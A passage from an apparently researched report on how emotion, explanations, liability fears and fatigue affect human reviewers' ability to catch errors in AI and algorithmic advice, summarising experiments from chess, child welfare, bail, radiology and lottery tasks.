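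People can adapt when a machine gets worse, but not immediately. In a chess experiment, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80 to 20 per cent after the twentieth trial. The share of good final moves fell from 70 to 21 per cent over the next five trials, then rose to 33 per cent in the last five. The moves players chose before seeing the AI's advice did not change in the same way, so the advice probably caused these changes.

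Misleading advice sometimes does less damage than this. In a trip-planning experiment, accuracy was 47 per cent before people saw wrong advice and 46 per cent afterwards.

### Explanations

Designers often add explanations to help reviewers see when a machine's reasoning is wrong. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this with 200 people, who judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than 15,000 dollars. The AI advising them was wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

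People who saw explanations found the AI's reasoning clearer. Those who found it clearer also trusted the AI more and considered it more responsible for the result, and both were associated with abandoning correct answers to follow wrong advice. In the statistical model, clarity had a harmful effect of 0.428 through trust and responsibility and a helpful effect of −0.255 independent of both, leaving a net harmful effect of 0.173.

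The net effect on accepting correct advice was almost identical, at 0.174. This would result if a clear explanation made people more willing to follow the AI in general without helping them tell good advice from bad.

However, Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations, not how clear people found them or how much they trusted the AI. The correlation between seeing explanations and abandoning correct answers was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The experiment therefore suggests how explanations could do harm, but it is weak evidence that they do so on average.

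Other evidence suggests that explanations often do not help. In a logical-reasoning experiment that Liu re-analysed, explanations did not make people more accurate when the AI was wrong. A tutorial helped some participants judge their own performance but did not help them resist wrong advice. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that both very technical and very simple explanations can increase misplaced trust.

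### What the child-welfare workers knew

The child-welfare call workers described earlier did much better. They worked in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 in August 2016. A software fault then made the system miscalculate some scores, often by wrongly counting items in a family's record as zero.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares cases that had similar displayed scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent of cases for investigation if the true score was higher than the displayed one, but only about 30 per cent of the others. The results of the investigations supported these decisions, as more than half of the underestimated cases investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases.

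Workers also resisted some errors in the opposite direction. They needed a supervisor's approval to decline a case that the system had marked for mandatory investigation, yet they investigated only 66 per cent of marked cases, and 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. They still followed the wrong label more often than not, and they were less successful with overestimated scores below the highest range.

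*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* proposes possible reasons for the workers' success but could not test them, because it analysed past decisions. The workers had information that the score did not reflect, because they had heard the call and could open the family's records, which still contained the correct details. They had also learned to do the job without a score. The system did not explain its scores, which may have helped by giving workers a reason to read the records themselves.

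The workers may never have noticed that a particular score was wrong. Someone who listens to the call and reads the records forms their own view of the risk, and if they give that view enough weight, they will correct some errors without looking for them. The workers did take some account of the score, since they investigated 71 per cent of the highest-risk cases after the system arrived, up from 58 per cent before. But workers who have always worked with a score might not develop the same independent judgement.

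### Conditions that favour detection

Reviewers seem most likely to catch an error when they have evidence that does not come from the machine and know how to interpret it. The call workers had both. The emissions participants had the original tables, but many did not understand the rules well enough to use them. Reviewers with both evidence and expertise can still miss errors if they give the machine's answer too much weight, as the Greek teachers did when they had an answer list.

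Making it easier for reviewers to object would probably help only where they object too rarely, because some of the extra objections would be to correct outputs.

None of these studies reports measuring emotion. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes to AI, Goulas and colleagues asked about ability and fairness, and Matschak and colleagues asked about trust and responsibility. These are mainly beliefs about the machine, and a participant could believe an AI is competent but still be afraid of it.

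The results therefore come from people in whatever mood they happened to be in, who may not have been calm. In the randomised experiments, moods should have been similar on average across the groups, so they are unlikely to explain the differences between conditions. But frightened or angry participants could have caught more or fewer errors than the rest, and the averages would not show this.

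## How emotion changes the use of machine advice

Some experiments on advice have induced or measured emotion, but they mostly recorded how far people followed the advice, not whether they noticed when it was wrong. They are therefore better evidence about how willing reviewers are to follow a machine than about how well they catch its mistakes.

### Weight of advice

Several of these experiments use the weight of advice, the measure described earlier of how far someone moves from a first estimate towards the advice. As a formula, it is:

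weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it. When two people are equally well informed, each should give the other's estimate a weight of about 0.5, because averaging cancels some of their errors. Most people give other people's advice less weight than that.

The vertical lines in the formula remove the direction of the change. Suppose the radiologist first puts the chance of a bleed at 12 per cent and then sees the software's estimate of 4 per cent. Her weight of advice is 0.25 whether she moves down to 10 per cent or up to 14 per cent, away from the advice. *Humans in XAI* (2024), an experiment on AI advice, avoided the measure because it misses this kind of reaction. The formula also fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by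 zero.

The benefit of giving advice a high weight depends on how good the advice is. Suppose a man weighs 160 pounds and two people both initially guess 180. One gives advice a weight of 0.2 and the other 0.5. The table shows how far off each person's final guess would be.

| Advice | Final error at a weight of 0.2 | Final error at a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 165 pounds (nearly right) | 17 pounds | 12.5 pounds |
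| 210 pounds (badly wrong) | 26 pounds | 35 pounds |

People who are more receptive to advice do better than others when the advice is good and worse when it is bad. An experiment that offers only good advice will therefore make them look like better judges.

### Anger, gratitude and anxiety with human advisers

*Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) reports the best-known experiments on incidental emotion and advice. In the first, students guessed the weights of three people from photographs. They next watched one of three film clips, which showed a man being treated unfairly, a man receiving an unexpected favour from his colleagues, or fish at the Great Barrier Reef. They then saw guesses that another participant had supposedly made, and guessed again.

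| Average weight of advice | Anger | Neutral | Gratitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (109 people) | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Experiment 2 (107 people) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

In the first experiment, the angry and neutral groups differed by 0.58 standard deviations, about twice the average effect of induced fear on risk-taking. The grateful students also ended up the most accurate. But the researchers had set all the advice within 10 pounds of the truth, so people who used it more were likely to improve. Gino and Schweitzer noted that gratitude could make people less accurate if the advice was bad.

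These results have a more serious problem. In 2025 Harvard University revoked Francesca Gino's tenure after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. On *Blinded By Anger Or Feeling The Love*, Many Co-Authors' web page about where the paper's data came from, Maurice Schweitzer states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he does not have what he would need to reproduce the results. This is not evidence that the results are false, but they should count for little until someone else repeats the experiments.

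The same caution applies to a 2012 paper by Gino, Alison Wood Brooks and Schweitzer, which would otherwise be very relevant to reviewers. They reported that anxious people sought more advice and relied on it more, apparently because anxiety made them less confident in their own judgement. Anxious people were also worse at telling good advice from bad and at discounting advice from people with a conflict of interest. If this is right, a frightened radiologist would follow the software more often and be worse at judging when to follow it.

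In 2014, a different research team published five experiments that offer some support for the result on anger. The team proposed that an emotion's effect on advice-taking depends on whether it is pleasant and whether it is about oneself or someone else. Gratitude and anger are both about someone else, so gratitude should make an adviser seem more worth listening to and anger less so. Pride and shame are about oneself, so proud people should take less advice and ashamed people more. The team found that the two features combined to influence how much advice people took.

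It is unclear whether anger affects trust in software as it affects trust in people. Gino and Schweitzer expected anger to reduce trust in an adviser because people usually become angry about what another person has done, and then carry the feeling over to other people. By that logic, a radiologist who is angry with a lorry driver might give less weight to a colleague's opinion but as much weight as ever to a score produced by software. Alternatively, she might distrust the software too because people made it.

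### Mood and trust in automation

In 2011 Stephanie Merritt showed people film clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then had them screen X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated system. Happier participants liked and trusted the system more throughout the task.

Early in the task, how much people liked the system predicted how much they relied on it. Their trust in the system predicted reliance only later, and their beliefs about its accuracy never had a significant direct effect. So a reviewer's mood may matter most when the software is new to her and she has little other basis for judging it.

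Merritt randomly assigned the film clips people watched, but not how much they liked or trusted the system. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mood affects attitudes to a machine, but weaker evidence that those attitudes cause people to rely on it. Greater reliance would also have helped on images the system judged correctly and done harm on those it got wrong.

### Advice about a lottery

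Since 2023, researchers at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld in Germany have published a series of studies on emotion and AI advice. Several of them use a gambling task by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which people compare ten pairs of lotteries. In the original version, lottery A pays 2.00 or 1.60 dollars and lottery B pays 3.85 or 0.10 dollars. The chance of winning the larger prize is 10 per cent in the first pair and rises by 10 points with each pair. In pair number k, the average winnings in dollars are:

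lottery A = 1.60 + 0.04k

lottery B = 0.10 + 0.375k

Lottery A pays more on average in the first four pairs, and lottery B pays more from the fifth onwards. Participants choose the pair at which to switch from A to B. Someone who cares only about average winnings switches at the fifth pair, and a more cautious person switches later.

An animated robot head, Flobi or Floka, then recommends a switching point, and participants choose again. *Humans in XAI* based the recommendation on each person's answers to eleven questions on topics such as their willingness to take risks at work. The system compared each answer with the median in a large German survey and added or subtracted a point. The designers gave the head large round eyes and other baby-like features, which people tend to find trustworthy, so its advice may be more persuasive than a plain score on a caseworker's screen.

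This kind of advice suggests how much risk would suit the participant, based on a rough score, so it cannot be wrong in the way that a missed bleed is. Participants who reject it may have a more accurate idea of their own tastes than the score gives. *Humans in XAI* treats the recommended choice as the best one for each person, but the study had no independent way to check this.

Christian Schütze and colleagues published the first of these studies in 2023, and *Human Factors in XAI*, a doctoral dissertation (Lammert, 2025), summarises it. In two laboratory experiments, participants spent five minutes recalling an event that had made them happy or anxious. In the second experiment, they also received advice from an apparent AI whose behaviour the researchers simulated. The advice came with an explanation meant to counteract the effect of their emotions.

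Only six people, about a quarter of the participants, changed their choice afterwards, and some people moved away from the advice. The effects of happiness and anxiety on risk-taking also tended to be the opposite of what the appraisal-tendency framework predicts. Neither result is reliable with so few participants, but both show why researchers need to record the direction of a change as well as its size.

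*Humans in XAI* was much larger, with 742 online participants, but did not induce any emotion. It compared several ways of explaining the advice:

- a full list of the person's answers and how each had affected the recommendation
- three selected arguments, which the researchers call a guided explanation
- a message about the person's current feelings, for example that negative emotions might be biasing their choice
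- the statement "Another decision is inappropriate!"
- no explanation

People relied on the advice more when given the guided explanation than when given the full list. According to Lammert, they were also more likely to follow it than people given no explanation. Yet among those who followed the advice, people given no explanation reported more trust in the system than those given the guided one. An employer who only asked reviewers how much they trusted the software might therefore misjudge how often they followed it.

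### Calm and aroused users

Thommes, Lammert and colleagues (2024), in *Human Emotions in AI Explanations*, tested whether the best explanation depends on a person's emotional state. They ran a similar experiment with the same five conditions and split participants at the median level of arousal. The more aroused half gave the advice more weight when it came with a guided explanation or the message about their feelings than with no explanation. The calmer half gave it more weight with no explanation than with a guided one. How pleasant people felt made no consistent difference.

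Lammert suggests that short explanations suit emotionally aroused people because they have less capacity for complex information. This would be a concern in human review, because an aroused reviewer may be persuaded by the fact that the software has given reasons, without checking whether they are good ones. The experiment could not show whether short explanations persuaded people in this way or helped them understand the advice better.

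Thommes and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but not arousal, so aroused participants may have differed from calm ones in other ways, such as being less familiar with gambling tasks. The two halves also mixed different emotions, because fear, anger and excitement all involve high arousal. If anxiety makes people take more advice and anger makes them take less, as research on human advisers suggests, the average for a group containing both would depend on how many people felt each.

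Paderborn University's *Between excitement and composure* (2026) describes a later experiment by Maurice Pape, Lammert and Kirsten Thommes with 73 participants, who imagined situations chosen to evoke different emotional states and then worked on a task that was either solvable or impossible. The researchers measured participants' heart rates and asked how they felt. People with low or high arousal were more likely to follow the AI's recommendations than people with moderate arousal.

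Dividing people into a calmer half and a more aroused half could easily hide such a pattern. For example, if the calmest quarter accepted 60 per cent of recommendations, the two middle quarters 40 per cent, and the most aroused quarter 60 per cent, both halves would average 50 per cent and arousal would seem to make no difference.

However, the U shape depends heavily on the people at the two ends, and a quarter of 73 participants is only about 18, so a few unusually compliant people among the calmest or most aroused could produce it. Heart rate is also an imperfect guide to emotion, since someone's heart may beat faster from effort on an impossible task rather than from distress.

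Pape suggests that moderately aroused people examine AI recommendations more critically. This fits the older idea that moderate arousal helps people concentrate on what matters. But people can also reject advice because they are stubborn or have not read it. If moderately aroused people are more critical, they should reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting many more of the right ones. The university reports only how readily people followed the recommendations.

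### Angry users

In *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?* (Lammert, 2025), every participant went through a procedure designed to make them angry and then played the lottery game with AI advice. Some received a guided explanation, some the message about their feelings, and some no explanation. Half had also been told beforehand to stay neutral and analytical. Angry people relied on the advice more with either kind of explanation than with none.

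Since every participant was angry, the experiment cannot show what effect anger had. A short explanation may make people more likely to follow advice whatever their mood. *Humans in XAI* found this for the guided explanation without making anyone angry. But Thommes and colleagues found the opposite among calm participants, so anger or high arousal could still partly explain the result.

A calm comparison group, which Lammert's design lacks, would help to settle this. Suppose angry people gave advice an average weight of 0.5 with an explanation and 0.3 without one. If the figures for calm people were 0.6 and 0.4, the explanation would have added 0.2 in both groups. Anger would have made people take less advice without changing how they responded to an explanation. If the figures for calm people were both 0.4, the explanation would have worked only on angry people.

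### An accidental error

One of the German studies did accidentally include a mistake by the machine. In *Influence of prior and task-generated emotions on XAI explanation retention and understanding*, Richter, Schütze and colleagues analysed data from 43 people who had recalled either a frightening or a happy event. The robot head then advised them on the lottery and explained how each of their answers had affected its estimate of their appetite for risk. Because of a programming error, most participants heard a wrong explanation of their answer about their attitude to the future.

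Afterwards, participants indicated whether each answer had raised or lowered the estimate. The head had explained one answer wrongly, and 80 per cent of the fear group agreed with that explanation, compared with 57 per cent of the happy group. At first sight, fear made people more willing to accept a machine's error.

But the participants were reporting how the system had used their answers, not whether it had used them correctly. Those who agreed with the wrong explanation may therefore have noticed the mistake and remembered it accurately, rather than failed to catch it. Richter and colleagues also suggest that frightened people might have misremembered their own answers because they had become gloomier about the future since giving them.

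The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. If everyone heard the wrong explanation, the percentages correspond to 16 of 20 people and 13 of 23, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Richter and colleagues' earlier version of the paper (2025) had only 24 participants, and the figures were 80 and 44 per cent, so the gap was smaller in the larger sample.

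The fear group was not very frightened either. It did not report feeling significantly worse than the happy group, and its typical arousal rating was 2 on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (aroused), compared with 1 for the happy group.

Richter and colleagues also used software to detect sudden signs of arousal in participants' faces during the explanations. People who showed more of these signs were less likely to remember correctly how the answer had affected the estimate. Each additional sign was associated with about 27 per cent lower odds of a correct response. Arousal may have interfered with understanding, or the explanation may have confused people and made them look agitated.

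Some participants objected aloud when they thought the head had made a mistake, which is the most useful detail for future research. Some of these objections were to the wrong explanation (hits) and others were to correct ones (false alarms), but Richter and colleagues did not use them to measure sensitivity. They analysed how well people remembered and understood the explanations they had objected to. The frightened group understood them less well (p = 0.04), but this does not show which group was better at spotting the real error.

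### Following advice and catching errors

An emotion that makes people follow more advice could make them better reviewers, worse ones or neither. In each of the table's invented examples, people receive a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, and d′ measures how well they tell the two apart.

| Reviewer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60% | 40% | 0.51 |
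| More willing to follow any advice | 75% | 57% | 0.51 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 75% | 25% | 1.35 |
| More willing, and worse at telling them apart | 75% | 70% | 0.15 |

The last three reviewers all accept 75 per cent of the right advice, so an experiment with only right advice would show no difference between them. But out of 100 wrong recommendations, the third reviewer would accept 25 and the fourth would accept 70. Gino and Schweitzer's experiments could not reveal such a difference, because all the advice was close to the truth. The lottery experiments are even harder to interpret, because nobody knows which recommendations were right.

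Researchers could, for example, repeat the dermatology experiment that Liu re-analysed, but first randomly assign the professionals to watch a frightening, infuriating or neutral film. They could then compare how often each group abandoned a right answer for wrong advice and how often it accepted a useful correction. They would need many participants, because each person in that experiment saw only five wrong recommendations, which gives only a rough estimate of that person's ability to spot them.

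Such an experiment would also test two conflicting predictions. If the effect depends on arousal, as Thommes and colleagues suggest, fear and anger should have similar effects on how much people accept advice that comes with an explanation. If people respond to a machine as they reportedly do to human advisers, fear should make them accept more of its advice and anger less. A frightened radiologist would then be more likely to accept the software's errors, and an angry one to reject its correct results.

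## Emotions provoked by the machine and by the job

The radiologist may never meet another careless lorry driver, but she works with the software every day. Its obvious mistakes may annoy her, and she may worry about what a court would think if she overruled it and was wrong. These emotions are integral, because they come from the work itself, but they can still mislead her. Yesterday's error is some evidence of how reliable the software is, but her annoyance may be stronger or last longer than that evidence justifies.

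### Abandoning an algorithm after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on how people react to a machine's mistakes. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted MBA students' percentile rank in their class. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

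The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. In the first, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for participants who saw both sets of forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes did not make them significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

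A reviewer who reacts this way will make more needless overrides, which can lead to worse decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges it studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Frustration is only one possible reason for such overrides.

Later research makes algorithm aversion look less general. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use algorithms "if they can (even slightly) modify them". In the 2015 experiments, people had to accept or reject the model for all forecasts at once. A reviewer can overrule a model case by case, and may therefore tolerate its mistakes better.

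A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI to humans when they think it is more capable and the task does not need tailoring to an individual. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which depended heavily on context and on how researchers studied it. Much of this work concerns people's general preferences, so it is weaker evidence of how they react just after seeing an error.

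### Anger or a change of belief

People might abandon an algorithm because they are angry with it, or because they now expect it to be wrong more often. Lammert describes anger as common when people deal with technology, but Dietvorst and colleagues did not measure anger. They asked about feelings only in an open question at the end about participants' thoughts and feelings.

In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.63 for people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own. Confidence in their own forecasts was almost the same in the two groups (2.70 and 2.66). Lower confidence in the model statistically explained part of the shift away from using it.

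Confidence did not fully explain people's choices. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecasts still chose the human forecasts, especially if they had seen the model at work. Dislike of the model could explain this, but so could a confidence scale that misses some of what people believe. Participants also rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have adjusted the rating to justify the choice.

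The effect was also smaller when the model's advantage was easier to see, as one would expect if people were updating their beliefs. The correlation between having seen both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model, calculated from the published test statistics, was about 0.38 in the first experiment. It was about 0.15 in the largest experiment, where the model's errors were about half the size of people's. But the second task, which involved airline passengers, also differed in other ways.

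In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) aimed to separate beliefs about an algorithm's ability from a dislike of choosing algorithms. Participants evaluated answers to economic questions and showed no sign of favouring answers from humans, so the study had little aversion to explain.

Some errors may provoke more emotion than others. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) showed 162 people fictional conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and apologised. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake. But when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman because of her sex, they preferred an apology that acknowledged the hurt. This finding concerns which apology people prefer, not whether they trust the chatbot afterwards.

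On balance, the evidence better supports a change of belief than anger as the explanation for needless overrides. To test this directly, researchers could show reviewers an error by the software, measure their anger and how accurate they expect the software to be, and then tell half of them its true error rate. If those who were told stopped making needless overrides, anger would not be needed to explain them.

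### Missing outrage

A reviewer can also feel too little emotion. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, had people read about a technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had found that in the first stage of hiring, either an algorithm or a personnel specialist systematically gave women lower ratings. Participants then rated their anger, outrage and disgust.

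Average outrage was 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The first 240 participants had not shown a significant difference, so the researchers enlarged the sample to about 800 and publicly registered that decision. Adding participants after a nonsignificant result makes a false positive more likely, but a replication with 1,503 people in Britain also found a difference, of 0.26 standard deviations, and four smaller replications found differences of 0.34 to 0.80.

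Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged by a discriminatory algorithm than by a discriminatory person because they don't believe an algorithm can be prejudiced. Participants rated the algorithm as less prejudiced, and adjusting for these ratings removed the gap in outrage. However, they rated prejudice just before outrage, which may have encouraged matching answers. Better evidence comes from another of the experiments, in which people were more outraged by a discriminatory algorithm if male programmers at a company known for sexism had created it.

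Studies disagree on whether people see algorithms as less prejudiced than humans. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who judged algorithms to be more sexist than humans for the same discriminatory act. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers. It is unclear why the results differ.

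Outrage motivates people to punish unfairness and to act together against it. Suppose half of a group of caseworkers would be outraged enough to report a colleague who discriminated against claimants. If their outrage were 0.26 standard deviations lower when software did the same thing, only about 40 per cent would report it. Missed machine errors would then become more likely, because more caseworkers would notice an unfair output and let it pass.

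Caseworkers have to notice discrimination before it can outrage them. The participants learned about it from an audit, but a caseworker sees one claimant at a time and may never see the pattern. Beliefs may do more harm than emotions at this stage. In Bigman and colleagues' first experiment, people rated the algorithm as twice as objective as the specialist (51 against 25 out of 100), and a caseworker who thinks software is objective has less reason to look for unfairness.

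### Defensive decisions

People make defensive decisions when they believe one option is best for their organisation or client but choose another to protect themselves. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a German public administration. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive, and 17 per cent said that at least half had been. Such decisions were more common in teams that looked for someone to blame after a failure.

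These figures may be too low, since managers had to admit to the behaviour and superiors decided whether to pass the survey on. The survey also didn't measure fear and, as with the child protection workers, someone can protect their career without feeling afraid.

Defensive decisions are not always cautious. Artinger and colleagues give the example of an investor who buys something overvalued because everyone else is buying it. A defensive reviewer likewise chooses whatever would be easiest to justify afterwards, which may mean accepting the software's output or overriding it.

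### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Studies of legal liability show which choice is easier to justify. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) told American adults about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard drug dose or a much larger one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability.

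*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. It included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
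| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The published figure of 60.07 for German doctors is evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

When the AI recommends the standard dose, accepting it is clearly safer for the doctor, because rejecting it means going against both the software and normal practice. Fear of blame would therefore make doctors accept standard advice even when they suspect it is wrong for a particular patient, and so leave more machine errors uncorrected.

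When the AI recommends an unusual dose, the doctor must choose between following it and following normal practice. Overriding the AI was not clearly safer in any group. In 2020 Americans rated overriding slightly worse than accepting. Tacconelli and colleagues found the two choices equivalent, although their test ruled out only differences of more than half a standard deviation.

The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71 among Americans between the two surveys. Attitudes may have changed, but the researchers also recruited participants through different companies.

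These ratings apply only after something has gone wrong. A doctor's overall legal risk is:

probability of harm × probability of liability if harm occurs

Suppose a doctor thinks that following the AI carries a 10 per cent risk of harm and rejecting it carries a 4 per cent risk. If the chance of liability after harm is 40 per cent for following and 60 per cent for rejecting, the overall risks of liability are 4 per cent and 2.4 per cent. Rejecting the advice is then safer for both doctor and patient. A doctor afraid of defending an override in court might think only about the 60 per cent and follow the AI.

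### A missed bleed in court

Other experiments closely resemble the radiologist's situation. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Jurors sided with the patient 56 per cent of the time when the case did not mention AI, 50 per cent when AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 per cent when AI had found it.

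If the software reports a bleed, accepting the report is much safer for the radiologist than rejecting it. If it clears the patient, agreeing gives her only a little protection, because half of the jurors would still blame her for a missed bleed. Overriding the clearance and ordering another scan is probably safer for her, since a patient who has had an unnecessary scan seldom has much to sue over. Fear of blame should therefore lead her to accept more of the software's false reports of bleeds and override more of its correct clearances.

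The verdicts give a rough idea of how far her criterion might move. Jurors blamed the radiologist about 1.5 times as often when she dismissed a real bleed that the software had found as when she and the software both missed one. If she considered only this risk and gave the wrongful rejection of a report 1.5 times as much weight, then with a d′ of 1.5 her criterion for rejecting reports would rise by ln 1.5 / 1.5, or about 0.27. Starting from c = 0, she would catch about 17 of 25 false reports instead of 19.

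The penalty depends on what jurors know. When Bernstein's team told jurors how often the AI wrongly cleared patients, the share siding against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI fell from one half to one third. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI warning. Nearly 75 per cent found fault if the radiologist had read the scan once, after the warning, compared with 53 per cent if the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

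The participants were members of the public judging invented cases, and the experiments did not test whether radiologists know about the penalty, fear it or change their decisions because of it.

### Cover for a risky decision

A recommendation can also make someone bolder. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss court. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation against money bail if the predicted risk was low or moderate. In borderline cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent.

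The recommendation added no new information about the defendant, so better predictions do not easily explain the change. Albright suggests that the recommendation let judges share the blame if someone they released committed a crime. Judges may also have treated it as a default that saved them effort. Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and likewise found that they used risk scores strategically to handle competing pressures.

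When a recommendation gives judges cover from blame, they override fewer of the correct recommendations but also fail to catch more of the wrong ones. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how accurate the recommendations are and on how defensively the judges decided without them.

In tennis, the awkwardness of a mistake can influence even very quick decisions. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge line calls, and a camera system, Hawk-Eye, publicly corrects any that were wrong. Reversing a call of "in" usually settles the point, but a wrong call of "out" has already stopped play, so the umpire has to decide whether to award or replay the point, which can start an argument.

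*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 matches in which officials' line calls could not be challenged using technology with 589 in which they could. With challenges, wrong calls of "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls within 20 millimetres of the line, and wrong calls of "out" fell by 4.1 points. Accuracy for balls within 100 millimetres did not get worse. Officials seem to have become more willing to call close balls in, to avoid the more embarrassing mistake of wrongly calling them out. The study did not assign the technology to matches at random or measure how officials felt, and it involved a machine checking people rather than people checking a machine. But an employer who audits only one kind of reviewer error could cause a similar shift.

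*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that worry about how someone they had just met would see their choices could distort people's use of AI, even when this made them less successful. Almog and colleagues describe this worry as a reason people disregard AI recommendations, which would lead reviewers to override decisions needlessly. Discomfort can also lead people to agree with an AI. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) cites evidence that people conform partly because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing with an AI that appears to reason, which would lead reviewers to miss errors.

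### Alarms, distress and exhaustion

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after too many of them, especially false ones. Suppose software checks 1,000 head scans, 20 of which show a bleed. It flags 18 of the bleeds and 98 healthy patients, so 84 per cent of its 116 alarms are false. If the radiologist has time to check only 60 alarms properly and dismisses the rest unread, she will needlessly override the software on about nine real bleeds. If she accepts the rest unread, she will miss about 47 of the machine's errors. Overload can cause either mistake, depending on whether it is easier to dismiss an alarm or accept it.

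The radiologist in this example need not feel anything. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models alarm fatigue in a similar way, as a limit on how many recommendations someone can respond to. It also models the opposite, where people rely more on an algorithm the more often they see its recommendations. These are mathematical models, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

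Several causes could look the same in a record of dismissed alarms. The table shows how researchers might distinguish them.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Too little time | Dismissals rise when the queue is long and fall when it is short |
| Less trust in the alarms | Dismissals continue after a rest but fall once reviewers learn that the alarms have improved |
| Exhaustion | Performance also falls on unrelated tasks and recovers after a rest |
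| Annoyance | Dismissals rise with reported anger, even when workload and expected accuracy stay the same |

Exhaustion is not an emotion, since someone can be tired and calm. If tired reviewers look less closely, they will miss more errors and make more needless overrides. If they instead accept more outputs, as factory inspectors often pass more items late in a shift, they will miss more errors but make fewer needless overrides.

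The effects of distressing material are harder to separate from those of fatigue because the two often occur together. Content moderators may spend whole shifts checking violent or abusive posts that software has flagged. A moderator who looks away from a horrifying video sees less of the evidence, and so is less able to tell whether the video is harmful. One who has watched many such videos may find a milder one harmless by comparison and wrongly overrule the software's decision to remove it. One who is still upset may wrongly accept the removal of a harmless news report. These predictions are inferences from research on attention and mood, and they conflict, so knowing that a moderator is distressed doesn't tell us which mistake they will make.

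An experiment could separate the effects of distress and fatigue by randomly assigning moderators to short or long shifts and to distressing or dull material, with some known software errors in each. If accuracy fell equally on long shifts with either kind of material, fatigue would be the more likely cause. Distress would be more likely if accuracy fell within the first half-hour of distressing material but not of dull material. The errors in both sets would need to be equally difficult, because a violent video may be harder to classify than a dull one even for someone it does not upset.

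## Ways to limit the effect of emotion on review

A remedy can make reviewers calmer, or change how often they follow the software, without helping them catch its mistakes. A better test of a remedy is whether reviewers object to more wrong outputs without objecting to many more sound ones. If an emotion has changed how much evidence a reviewer needs before objecting, a remedy that reverses the change would also be useful. Most research on controlling emotion measured feelings or risk-taking, so applying it to reviewers requires some inference.

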